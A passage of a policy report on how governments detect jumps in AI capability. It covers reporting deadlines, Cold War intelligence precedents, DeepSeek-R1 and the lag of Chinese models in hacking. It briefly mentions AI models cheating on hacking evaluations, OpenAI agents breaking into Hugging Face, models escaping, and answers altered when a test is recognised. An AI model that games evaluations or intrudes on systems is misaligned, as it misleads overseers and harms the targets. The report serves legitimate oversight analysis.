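If the developer keeps the model in-house and uses it to speed up AI research, the model report and the transparency report never fall due. The 30 days of federal access are counted back from a release date, and here there is none. The developer could also argue that it didn't have to notify the EU about a model it never meant to sell there. If nothing goes wrong, the only report left is the quarterly state summary, which arrives on day 60 on average. Even that summary could omit the main danger, because faster AI research does not by itself fit the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk.

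The delay also matters more in this case. If AI research proceeds twice as fast, a doubling time of 4.7 months falls to 2.35, and task length grows by 79% in 60 days instead of 34%. If the developer replaces its internal model every 45 days, the average summary describes a model that staff stopped using 15 days earlier. Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress just by running, without a new large training run. He also thinks the danger of such models may be less obvious than that of models with immediately harmful abilities.

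In April 2025 Clymer and colleagues wrote that the American and British institutes had no way to track models in internal use. They suggested that governments test such models continuously and consider new legal powers to intervene quickly. Continuous testing would suit this case better than any reporting deadline, because officials would not have to wait for the developer to recognise a jump. If developers had to report capability gains within 15 days, officials would at least hear of the jump by day 23, about three weeks before the developer replaced the model.

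### What shorter deadlines cost

A developer that must report quickly has less time to check whether a gain is real. Suppose a law requires a report whenever a new model's success rate on a test is at least 20 percentage points above its predecessor's. If both models actually succeed half the time, and each makes ten attempts, 25% of comparisons will trigger a report. With 100 attempts each, 0.3% will. Ten developers that each made 20 comparisons a year would send about 50 false alarms a year with ten attempts per model, and fewer than one with 100.

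More computers can run the extra attempts at the same time, but someone still has to read the results. AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so the raw scores a developer reported within hours might reflect a model's skill at cheating.

Early reports also tend to lack detail, and the state laws require only a few basic facts about an incident. A developer that learns more "may file an amended report", according to the State of California, but does not have to. The EU's Code is better in this respect because it requires updates every four weeks. A law could combine a three-day alert with a compulsory full report after 15 days, so that a developer would not have to choose between speed and accuracy.

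Fifty false alarms a year could also overload a small office, and staff who have investigated dozens of them may be slow to act on a real warning. Each report creates another copy of sensitive information. If each had a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak among 50 would be about 40%. An early report is especially risky if it describes unfixed software flaws. Developers could leave those details out of the first alert, since officials need to know that a model can find serious flaws long before they need a list of them.

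### Does the trigger matter more than the deadline?

Suppose a share q of jumps triggers a report within d days, and officials learn of the others from quarterly summaries after 60 days on average. The average delay is then at most

q × d + (1 − q) × 60

| Share of jumps that trigger a report | 15-day deadline | 3-day deadline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | 60 days |
| 50% | 37.5 days | 31.5 days |
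| 90% | 19.5 days | 8.7 days |
| All | 15 days | 3 days |

Under current law, almost no jumps would trigger a report, so the trigger matters more than the deadline. A rule that caught half of all jumps would save 22.5 days on average even with a 15-day deadline, while a shorter deadline alone would save almost nothing. If the rule caught 90% of jumps, the deadline would matter more, because cutting it to three days would save almost 11 days on average and catching the remaining jumps would save only 4.5. These figures assume that the quarterly summaries mention every jump. If they don't, a broad trigger matters even more.

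A capability trigger is harder to write than a deadline, though. The law would have to specify the tests and the number of tokens, or a developer could avoid reporting by testing less thoroughly. Tests also become obsolete as models improve. Models now solve Zero Energy in every completed run, so a trigger based on it could not detect the next jump. An agency would need the power to replace the tests within weeks.

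## How governments detected earlier technological surprises

A reporting duty works only if developers obey it. During the Second World War and the Cold War, governments had to find out about new technology that their rivals usually wanted to hide. Declassified documents and historical research now show how well they did.

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the American historian Roberta Wohlstetter introduced a distinction between signals, which are pieces of evidence that point to a particular danger, and noise, which is the irrelevant or misleading evidence around them. She found that American officials had received many signals before Japan's attack in December 1941 but had not picked them out from the noise. Signals are much easier to pick out afterwards, when everyone knows which evidence mattered.

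### The Soviet atomic test of 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. Five days later, a US Air Force weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska carrying filters designed to catch radioactive debris, and technicians found traces of it on them. Burr (2009), who edited the declassified records for the National Security Archive, writes that this was the detection system's 112th alert. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the first 111.

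The Air Force could tolerate so much noise because it could check alerts. More flights collected more air, and a contractor and the Los Alamos laboratory analysed the debris separately. The US Navy found fallout in rainwater it had been secretly collecting in Alaska and Washington. British planes also picked up traces after a warning from the Americans. The scientists concluded that the Soviets had exploded a plutonium bomb, and dated the explosion to within a few days. According to Foreign Policy, President Truman received the first report of abnormal radioactivity on 9 September, 11 days after the test. He announced the test on 23 September, 25 days after it took place.

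Forecasts of the test had been much less successful. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the official estimate from 1946, when analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they had made the estimate more precise but less accurate, with mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. Steury writes that the estimate last appeared on 24 August 1949, but Burr cites a CIA paper that repeated it on 20 September, 17 days after the plane had collected the debris. The CIA's analysts had little contact with the people doing the scientific investigation.

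They had also discounted a very good signal. Chemists can use exceptionally pure calcium to extract uranium metal from ore. In January 1947, reports from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, showed that it was shipping 30 tons of such calcium a month. The United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year, so Bitterfeld's output was about 70 to 120 times as large. Lowenhaupt (1973), in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, recalls that intelligence officers measured the noise by asking which ordinary German industries used calcium, and how much. No ordinary use could account for the shipments.

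The calcium was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. But the analysts trusted pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union did not have enough ore for a project of that size. The Soviets were already mining deposits that the analysts did not know about. Steury suggests that the analysts, most of whom were scientists, may have been uncomfortable with "softer" information from spies. The analysts also based their timetable on the American project, although Soviet physicists had information from espionage and already knew that a bomb could work.

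The Americans were lucky with the timing, too. They began to organise a detection system in September 1947, but an interim network was not running routinely until the spring of 1949. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb project, says that its scientific leader, Igor Kurchatov, had originally promised that a bomb would be ready in 1947. If Kurchatov had met that date, the network would not have been ready to detect the test.

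### Sputnik in 1957

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Many Americans were shocked, partly because a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit might soon be able to carry a nuclear weapon to the United States. President Eisenhower had been expecting something like it. Ryan and Keeley (2017) describe the earlier forecasts in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*. In a national estimate of December 1955, US intelligence judged that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958. In January 1957, the CIA's director told the National Security Council that they could do it early that year. In a March estimate, US intelligence added that the Soviets would probably make a major effort to be first.

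Ryan and Keeley distinguish strategic warning, which is notice to leaders that an event is coming, from tactical warning, which is notice of when. The CIA gave good strategic warning but had only fragments of tactical warning. In April 1957 its analysts saw signs of an approaching launch but could not tell whether the Soviets were preparing to test a missile or launch a satellite. In July, a report quoted a Soviet scientist as saying the launch would take place in September or October. A report on 30 September left the impression that the launch was not imminent.

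Eisenhower could have acted on the strategic warning. CIA officials had warned since 1954 that the first country to launch a satellite would gain great prestige. In 1955 his administration still chose a Navy satellite project over an Army proposal that could have been ready a year earlier. He wanted to keep the satellite separate from military missiles and to establish that any country's satellites could pass over another's territory. These were respectable reasons, but he did not think being second would matter much, and he badly misjudged how the public would react. Ryan and Keeley doubt that more detailed intelligence would have changed his mind.

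Some people who needed the warning never received it. Eloise Page, who collected scientific intelligence for the CIA, recalled urging the head of an intelligence committee in July 1957 to circulate what her office knew. He refused because the information came from the Soviets and he did not believe anything they said. Page also remembered having the likely launch dates by May, but Ryan and Keeley found no report of them from before July. Two congressional committees received eight briefings on Soviet missiles in 1956 and 1957, but the records do not mention the satellite forecast. A few senior members of Congress did hear about it. After the launch, Eisenhower kept the intelligence secret, so the public could not know that his calm was well founded.

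Ryan and Keeley published their account in the CIA's journal, and the agency would prefer to call Sputnik an intelligence success. The historian Vince Houghton told Code and Dagger (*CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents*, 2017) that agencies sometimes produce documents like this to protect themselves from blame. But the dated estimates support Ryan and Keeley's main claim, because the first came more than 21 months before the launch.

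### Soviet biological weapons

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons while greatly expanding its own programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation founded in 1973 that officially did civilian biotechnology. According to *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999), it had 52 sites, and the whole system probably employed at least 50,000 people at its height. Civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any site.

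The Soviet biological weapons programme was hard to detect from outside because vaccine production and weapons production can use much of the same equipment. Zilinskas (2006) writes in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* that the government also prepared a cover story, or "legend", for every secret activity, so an outsider who discovered work on a dangerous virus would be told it was for a vaccine. Most of the scientists and technicians did not know the real purpose of their work.

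In 1979, an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk gave outsiders a physical clue to Soviet work on biological weapons. Wright (2001), in *Vladimir Pasechnik*, puts the deaths at 68. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but Western experts correctly suspected a laboratory leak. Davis writes that a senior British official nevertheless called the threat of biological weapons "nebulous". After the United States gave up its own biological weapons in 1969, Western governments had closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and moved knowledgeable staff to other work. Davis blames this on "nuclear blindness", the belief that only the size of the explosion matters.

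In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik walked into the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. He directed a Leningrad institute of Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons organization that had existed for 16 years by then. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed a biological weapons effort ten times as large as American or British intelligence had estimated.

British officials knew little about Pasechnik and at first treated his claims with caution. A British and American team first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and a second defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, confirmed Pasechnik's account in 1992. Both men had worked for Biopreparat, so they could say much less about the laboratories the defence ministry ran itself. Zilinskas considered those laboratories the larger and more important part of the programme, and in 2006 outsiders still knew very little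 about them.

### The missing physics papers

In 1942, an ally was keeping its nuclear fission research secret from the Soviet Union. Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, was an air force lieutenant and looked for new fission research in his spare time. According to the Linda Hall Library, he found no British, American or German papers from the previous two years. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) dates the disappearance of such papers to the end of 1940.

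Between one and two years after the papers stopped, Flyorov concluded that the research had become secret because other countries were trying to build an atomic bomb. He wrote to several scientists and officials, according to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*. Kurchatov did not reply to his 1942 letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, so Flyorov wrote to Stalin.

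The strength of such a signal depends on how likely silence would have been anyway:

odds after = odds before × (chance of silence with a secret project ÷ chance of silence without one)

Suppose Flyorov had thought a secret project 25% likely, which is odds of 1 to 3. Silence in the journals might be 90% likely if there was a project and 30% likely if there was not, since war takes physicists away from their usual research. Silence is then three times as likely with a project as without one, so the odds triple to 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. Even a correct inference would not have revealed how far a project had got. German papers had disappeared too, but Germany had in effect decided not to build a bomb.

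It is unclear how much the letter to Stalin mattered, because Soviet intelligence already had far better evidence. In July 1941 a British committee had concluded that a uranium bomb was possible, and a Soviet agent's copy of its report reached Moscow that October. Holloway says nothing happened because the German army was advancing on Moscow and because Lavrentiy Beria, who was in charge of intelligence, thought the information was so good that it might be a trap. On 28 September 1942 Stalin ordered research on a uranium bomb. Holloway links the order to later intelligence about German work and to advice from the physicist Abram Ioffe. Kovalchuk and colleagues credit the opinions of several scientists, supported by intelligence.

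American analysts later faced the same kind of silence from Soviet scientists, who had stopped openly discussing work related to atomic energy. By March 1948, CIA field reports claimed that no useful scientific information of any kind was leaving the Soviet Union. The analysts seem to have treated this mainly as a lack of data, and turned to estimates of ore and industrial capacity instead.

### Having evidence and believing it

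| Case | Event | First good evidence | When leaders acted on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic test | 29 August 1949 | 3 September 1949 | 23 September 1949 |
| Sputnik | 4 October 1957 | December 1955 | After the launch |
| Soviet biological weapons | Biopreparat founded in 1973 | Outbreak in 1979 | Between 1989 and 1992 |
| British bomb project | Report of July 1941 | October 1941 | 28 September 1942 |

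In three of these cases, governments had good evidence for almost a year or longer before their leaders acted on it. Most of the reporting lag therefore came after the evidence arrived, because officials distrusted the source, were busy with something more urgent, or did not think the news mattered.

The atomic test was different because the Air Force had built its detection system in advance and knew which laboratories would check an alert. Fresh fission debris also had no innocent explanation. Several laboratories had found it in different samples, which made the evidence harder to doubt than a defector's story or a Soviet scientist's boast.

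### Which traces AI leaves

A frontier developer also leaves traces that outsiders can look for, though most of them have ordinary explanations.

| Trace of AI development | Historical counterpart | Main source of noise |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Calcium from Bitterfeld | The same chips also serve customers |
| Buildings and electricity use | Activity at Soviet missile sites | A data centre can train models or run them |
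| Hiring | Movements of nuclear scientists | AI staff change jobs all the time |
| Halted publication | Missing fission papers | Companies already keep most important methods secret |
| Behaviour of a model outside the company | Anthrax at Sverdlovsk | Human hackers and ordinary software faults |

Officials could treat chips as Lowenhaupt's colleagues treated calcium, by estimating how many a company needs for its ordinary business and asking what the rest are for. If a company has a million chips and officials estimate that it needs between 500,000 and 800,000 to serve customers, that leaves between 200,000 and 500,000 for everything else. The uncertainty is 300,000 chips, three times as many as in the earlier example of a 29-day training run. Bitterfeld's calcium was a much clearer signal because it had hardly any other use.

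Satellite monitoring of data centres can help show how much computing a company has, but the buildings and their electricity use leave it unclear what that computing will produce. Analysts had a similar problem in 1957, when they had spy-plane photographs of a launch site but could not be sure what the rocket would carry.

Western intelligence tracked German scientists in the Soviet Union partly through their letters home, and identified one team because its members used the same post office box in Moscow. AI researchers are easier to follow, since many announce their new jobs online. If a company suddenly hired a lot of virologists, officials would have reason to ask what its models could do in biology. They would learn from the hiring what the company was working on, but not whether it had succeeded.

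Halted publication is a weaker signal today than it was for Flyorov. Suppose a company would stay silent about a new method 95% of the time after a capability jump and 90% of the time without one. Silence would then have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06, enough to raise the estimated probability of a jump from 25% to 26%. A sudden stop by a team that had published every month would be more informative. Some surprises also come from developers that publish a great deal, as DeepSeek did with R1.

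A model's behaviour can provide much stronger evidence. In July 2026, Hugging Face detected the intrusion by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI connected the attack to its own models. Like the anthrax outbreak, the break-in was an accident that exposed secret work to outsiders. A national cyber agency that collected reports of unusual attacks might notice a new capability without the developer's help. It would first have to rule out human attackers, and it would find no evidence if a company's models never escaped.

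### Where the comparison fails

The end of an AI training run produces nothing like the fallout from a bomb test. Radioactive debris from the Soviet test drifted across the Pacific, where American planes could collect it without entering Soviet territory, and scientists could work out from it what kind of bomb had exploded and roughly when. A finished AI model is a set of files in a data centre. Even electricity use may not fall when training ends, because the developer can give the chips another job immediately. A bomb test also shows at once that the bomb works, whereas nobody knows what a new model can do until someone has tested it thoroughly.

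Copying a model is also much easier than copying a bomb. The first Soviet bomb followed an American design that spies had supplied, but the Soviets still took four years after the first American test to explode one. They had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. Holloway cites official figures showing that more than 600,000 people worked on the project in 1951, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe. An effort of that size leaves traces. A thief who copied a model's files would need only a few chips to run it, so there might be no large project to detect.

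In 1957 the president knew far more about the coming satellite than the public did, but in 2026 a company's engineers may know more about an unreleased model than the president does. A government has some advantages when the company is on its own territory. The CIA could not send Biopreparat a questionnaire or inspect its laboratories, whereas Congress could require American developers to answer questions and admit testers. Those developers' employees can also call an official without defecting. Governments that track their own companies mainly through evidence visible from outside are using a harder method than necessary.

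The old methods are also slow compared with a capability jump. Officials needed about three years to confirm Pasechnik's account, and the Air Force needed more than a year to get its interim network running. If a jump takes six weeks, a government will have to rely on whatever it has already set up. The 1949 system is still a good template because it combined a cheap, unreliable alarm with checks by several independent laboratories. For AI, an unusual test score or a report from an employee could be the alarm, and testers with standing access to the model could check it within days. The Air Force did not need Soviet permission to fly its planes over the Pacific, but testers can't examine an unreleased model unless its developer agrees or is legally required to give them access.

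## Intelligence on foreign AI progress and the DeepSeek-R1 surprise

American officials can't order a Chinese developer to let testers in, so they have to learn about its models from what the company publishes, what other companies notice and what spies find out. In January 2025 a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, alarmed investors and politicians in the United States. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou, had already published most of the facts that alarmed them.

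### What an intelligence service can collect

The best evidence of what a foreign model can do is the model itself. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable open-weight models. Government testers can run such a model on their own computers and ask it anything without the developer knowing, but they learn little from this about the developer's next model.

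Papers show how a developer built its model. The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report", on the model underlying R1, gave the number of chips, the hours they ran and many details of the design. It omitted the sources of the training data and the cost of earlier experiments.

Chip purchases give a rough upper limit on a developer's computing power. Smuggling makes this limit less reliable because, as Barnett points out, smuggled chips may not appear in the financial and supply-chain records that analysts use to track hardware. He adds that states may keep large numbers of chips in secret military data centres. Even a perfect count would not show how well a company used its chips.

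Satellite images and electricity use can reveal a huge data centre, but DeepSeek did not need one. It trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, they would draw 2.9 megawatts, or 0.3% of the power of a one-gigawatt cluster. DeepSeek later reported in *Nature* that turning V3 into R1 had cost $294,000 on 512 chips. At the company's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the chips would have run for about 12 days, drawing 0.7 megawatts. An analyst could not have distinguished those 12 days from any others using satellite images of the data centre.

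Hiring is easier to follow. Barnett notes that few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret programme without anyone noticing. But an agency that tracked only researchers returning from American laboratories would have missed most of DeepSeek's team. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced more than 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers and found that over half had never studied or worked outside China.

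Intercepted messages and human sources can reveal an unreleased model's test results or planned release date, which the other methods rarely do. A human source can also say whether staff believe the results. But a source at one company may know nothing about its rivals, and China is making such sources harder to recruit. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling AI leaders to avoid visiting the United States. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (Potkin, 2026) reports that officials have since discussed making leaks of proprietary AI technology an offence under national security law.

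American companies can sometimes observe a foreign developer's work when it uses their models for distillation. In a November report with the House's China committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. An analyst can use the questions sent from these accounts to learn which skills a developer wants its model to have, but it is much harder to tell how well the new model learned them.

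A finished model may also show signs of distillation, but these are ambiguous. V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT, but it could have picked this up from the many ChatGPT answers on the open web. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation as a possible reason why K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was much weaker than American models at writing exploits. Distillation could explain the gap if the American models had refused to demonstrate the skill, but Moonshot may instead have put less effort into it.

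### DeepSeek-R1 by date

| Date | Event | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | DeepSeek releases V2 | The company could run a large model very cheaply; its prices set off a price war in China |
| 20 November 2024 | Preview of R1-Lite | DeepSeek claimed to match OpenAI's o1-preview on mathematics tests, and anyone could try the model online |
| 26 December 2024 | Release of V3 | The weights, the design and a reported training cost of $5.576 million |
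| 20 January 2025 | Release of R1 | The weights and the training method of a model that DeepSeek compared with o1 |
| 27 January 2025 | Share prices fall | Nvidia lost 17%, or nearly $600 billion, in one day |

DeepSeek calculated the training cost by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 per hour. Its paper stated that the total excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people still compared it with American companies' entire budgets. At the end of January, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips and had spent about $1.6 billion in total on servers. Both figures could be right, since a company can own a large cluster and use a small part of it for one training run.

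By 27 January, the claim about R1-Lite had been public for 68 days, the cost of V3 for 32 days, and R1 itself for a week.

### Who was surprised, and by what?

Investors seem to have been surprised mainly by what R1's low cost might mean for chip sales. President Trump called its release a "wake-up call" for American industry. Many specialists had noticed DeepSeek's progress earlier, with its V3 model. On the day V3 came out, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, publicly remarked on how small its budget was. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January that V3 was the real innovation and should have caught people's attention a month before, though he thought its cost was roughly in line with the existing trend. Amodei was arguing for export controls at the time and, as a competitor, had reason to play R1 down, but the release dates support his point about timing.

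Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, told the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that the White House had also been following DeepSeek since about November 2023, when the company released a coding model. This is Buchanan's own account of his foresight. Historians can check similar claims about Sputnik against dated intelligence estimates, but no comparable estimate of DeepSeek seems to be public.

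A failure of secret collection therefore does not explain the January shock well. Before 20 November, spies could have helped by reporting that DeepSeek had a working reasoning model. They could also have established how many chips the company had and how much it had learned from American models, both of which outsiders still dispute. But V3's capabilities and the cost DeepSeek claimed for it were public.

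Analysts had a harder job than the dates suggest, because many Chinese companies claimed in 2024 to have matched the best American models, and a sensible analyst would have discounted most of those claims. But an analyst who considered R1-Lite and V3 together at the end of December could have predicted R1. DeepSeek had shown it could train a model to reason, had promised to publish the result, and now had a much stronger model to start from. A government laboratory could have tested both models that week.

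The most likely failure was inattention. The evidence was in technical papers and on a public website, but many senior officials were preparing for a change of government, and R1 came out on the day of Trump's inauguration. Agencies may have written good warnings that no senior official read, as happened before Sputnik, or they may have written none.

A similar surprise followed 18 months later. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described the reaction. By then CAISI had been publishing assessments of Chinese models for months. DW, reporting on the market reaction to K3, noted that estimates of China's lag had shrunk from as much as five years to a few months, so anyone still relying on the older estimate was bound to be surprised.

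### Official assessments since R1

In an April 2025 report on DeepSeek, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned that the company sent Americans' data to China, had very probably used unlawful distillation, and appeared to rely on tens of thousands of restricted Nvidia chips. These findings matter for export controls and privacy, but an official would have learned little from them about whether R1 could help a hacker.

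The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released its evaluation of three DeepSeek models on 30 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation issued interim findings*. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that CAISI compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks and found the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, so many people already had the models before the government published its findings.

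CAISI has since become much faster. The table draws on its published assessments and, for the launch of GLM-5.3, on *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai (also called Zhipu) makes the GLM models.

| Model | Launch | Official assessment | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 253 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 8 July 2026 | 22 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 |
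| GLM-5.3 | By 17 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | At least 31 |

Officials had assessment results for K3 four days before its weights were due to be released on 27 July. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with selected partners, so a faster assessment could have given some warning for that model too. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a national-security assessment within 72 hours of every major release, according to *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), Huxiu's Chinese-language summary of the CNAS report. That is probably enough time for a first alarm, though even after a week the assessment of K3 was preliminary and covered only hacking.

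### How far behind are Chinese models?

CAISI estimates a model's lag by first placing models on a single capability scale, much as Ho and colleagues did. It then finds the earlier American model with the most similar capability and calculates the lag from that model's release date.

In May, CAISI (2026) published an evaluation that scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. A 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high as V4's. If V4 solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would be expected to solve it 93% of the time. V4 was about as capable as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

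DeepSeek's own tests had put V4 level with American models only two months old. CAISI had chosen its tests before seeing the results, and some were not public, so DeepSeek could not have trained on their answers. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check that it was running the model properly. An agency that relied on DeepSeek's paper would have thought China was six months closer to the frontier than CAISI did.

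The choice of test matters at least as much. On a set of difficult science questions, V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private test of translating software into other programming languages, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The gap looks small on tests where both models score near full marks. This may help explain why China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of only about 3%.

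The gap seems narrower in hacking than in general ability, and it may be closing. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was similar overall to an American model from six months earlier, but that its hacking ability was similar to that of one from only four months earlier. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found the same four-month lag on short hacking tasks, but a lag of nearly seven months on a simulated company network.

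How far Kimi K3 lags behind the leading American models depends on what testers count. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested K3 on the same 32-step network that Claude Mythos Preview had been the first to take over. K3 took it over once in ten attempts, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But on average it reached only step 17, about as far as Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. The lag is therefore a little over three months by the first complete attack and about five by average progress. K3 also gained full control of the target in none of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20 on average.

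GLM-5.3 came closer. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and favours strict controls. Outside Anthropic, the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 further behind than Anthropic's comparison suggests.

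The House Homeland Security Committee concluded in November that officials could no longer assume a safe six-month lead in hacking. A week later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen China's lag to nine months. Both may prove right, since the committee described only the current state of hacking and Ahmed was making a forecast. It seems wise to plan on foreign attackers having a new American hacking ability within about four months, even if the average lag is longer.

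All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, so CAISI's eight-month gap is between each country's best *released* models. The gap between their best unreleased models could be larger or smaller.

### Who is supposed to watch foreign AI

President Biden's national security memorandum of 24 October 2024 required intelligence agencies to help review the government's intelligence priorities, to better identify foreign threats to American AI and chip companies. It also required the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, to find the weak points in the AI supply chain and the most likely ways foreigners would disrupt or compromise them. These tasks were more about protecting American technology than about measuring Chinese progress, and they came less than four weeks before the R1-Lite preview, too late to change much.

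The order that ended the reporting duty Biden had imposed also required the national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind. Trump issued a memorandum on the same subject, NSPM-11, in June 2026, and it seems to have replaced Biden's in practice.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains the clearest instruction on foreign progress. Under the plan, the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department, CAISI and two White House offices are to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that could affect national security. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* traces CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation to the same plan. But an action plan is easier to drop than a law, and outsiders can't easily tell how much the agencies have done.

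A month later, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced that she would cut ODNI's staff by more than 40%. She also closed the group that wrote its long-term forecasts. A smaller office may pass on news faster, but it may be less able to cover subjects that fall between agencies, such as DeepSeek, which involved technology, trade and China. In December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, whose work includes assessing how rivals are pursuing the most advanced systems. That should help with forecasts, but a committee of senior officials is unlikely to notice a new model posted on a Chinese website.

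Agencies can also use AI to follow foreign AI progress. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said in mid-2026 that the agency had to adopt the technology quickly and could not wait for a risk-free approach (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). A model that reads Chinese could summarise every new technical paper within minutes of publication, though somebody would still have to read the summaries. If inattention was the main problem in January 2025, this might help more than another satellite would.

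### What other governments can see of American companies

A US ally would hope to hear of a jump in American AI capability from the developer or from Washington. Britain has the best access of any ally, through AISI, but the US-first testing request in September showed how easily Washington can interrupt it. Most other countries have to rely on press reports and the products they can buy.

An ally that tests only public products can be badly out of date. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 30 March 2026 that no public model could complete a simulated attack on a company's network. Eight days later, Anthropic announced a model that could. AISI was probably already testing it, but a country without such an institute would have had no reason to doubt the earlier finding.

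Allies can lose even their ordinary access to US models. Woodward and Rogoyski write that when the US government restricted Anthropic's two most advanced models in June, businesses and government users in allied countries lost them without warning. The restriction showed every ally that Washington took the models very seriously, but they could no longer use the models to find out why.

China gets no official briefings, but it can read leaks and everything American companies publish, including long reports on what new models can do. Potkin's sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried about Mythos, which Anthropic had never offered them, and feared that Washington might use it against China.

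Chinese hackers also have direct experience of American models. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it linked to the Chinese state, using Anthropic's coding agent to target about 30 organisations. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The group will have learned a good deal about what that model could do in a real attack, but it could not have learned about an unreleased successor this way.

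China would need an insider or access to the company's network to do that. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets for China's benefit. He had copied files, mostly about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, over the course of about a year before the company found out. A similar thief at a frontier developer today could tell Beijing about a jump before anyone had briefed the White House, and might also steal the model.

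### If Chinese developers stopped publishing

China may restrict access to its best models. Potkin reports that the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in the summer of 2026 to discuss limits on overseas access, including access to unreleased models. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system in which developers could not publish the most sensitive models, or could offer them only within China. The government had not decided by July, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights after the talks. China also has a strong reason to keep publishing, since its State Council, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, wants an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence".

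How much other governments lost would depend on how far China went. If developers kept their weights but still sold access online, foreign testers could still test the models, though with some difficulty. They had to test K3 this way, and Moonshot's hosting limited them to a selection of their hacking tests. A developer can also read whatever testers send to its servers, so American officials could not use classified material, and the developer might recognise the test and change the model's answers. CAISI did not have this problem with V4 because it ran the model on chips it had rented.

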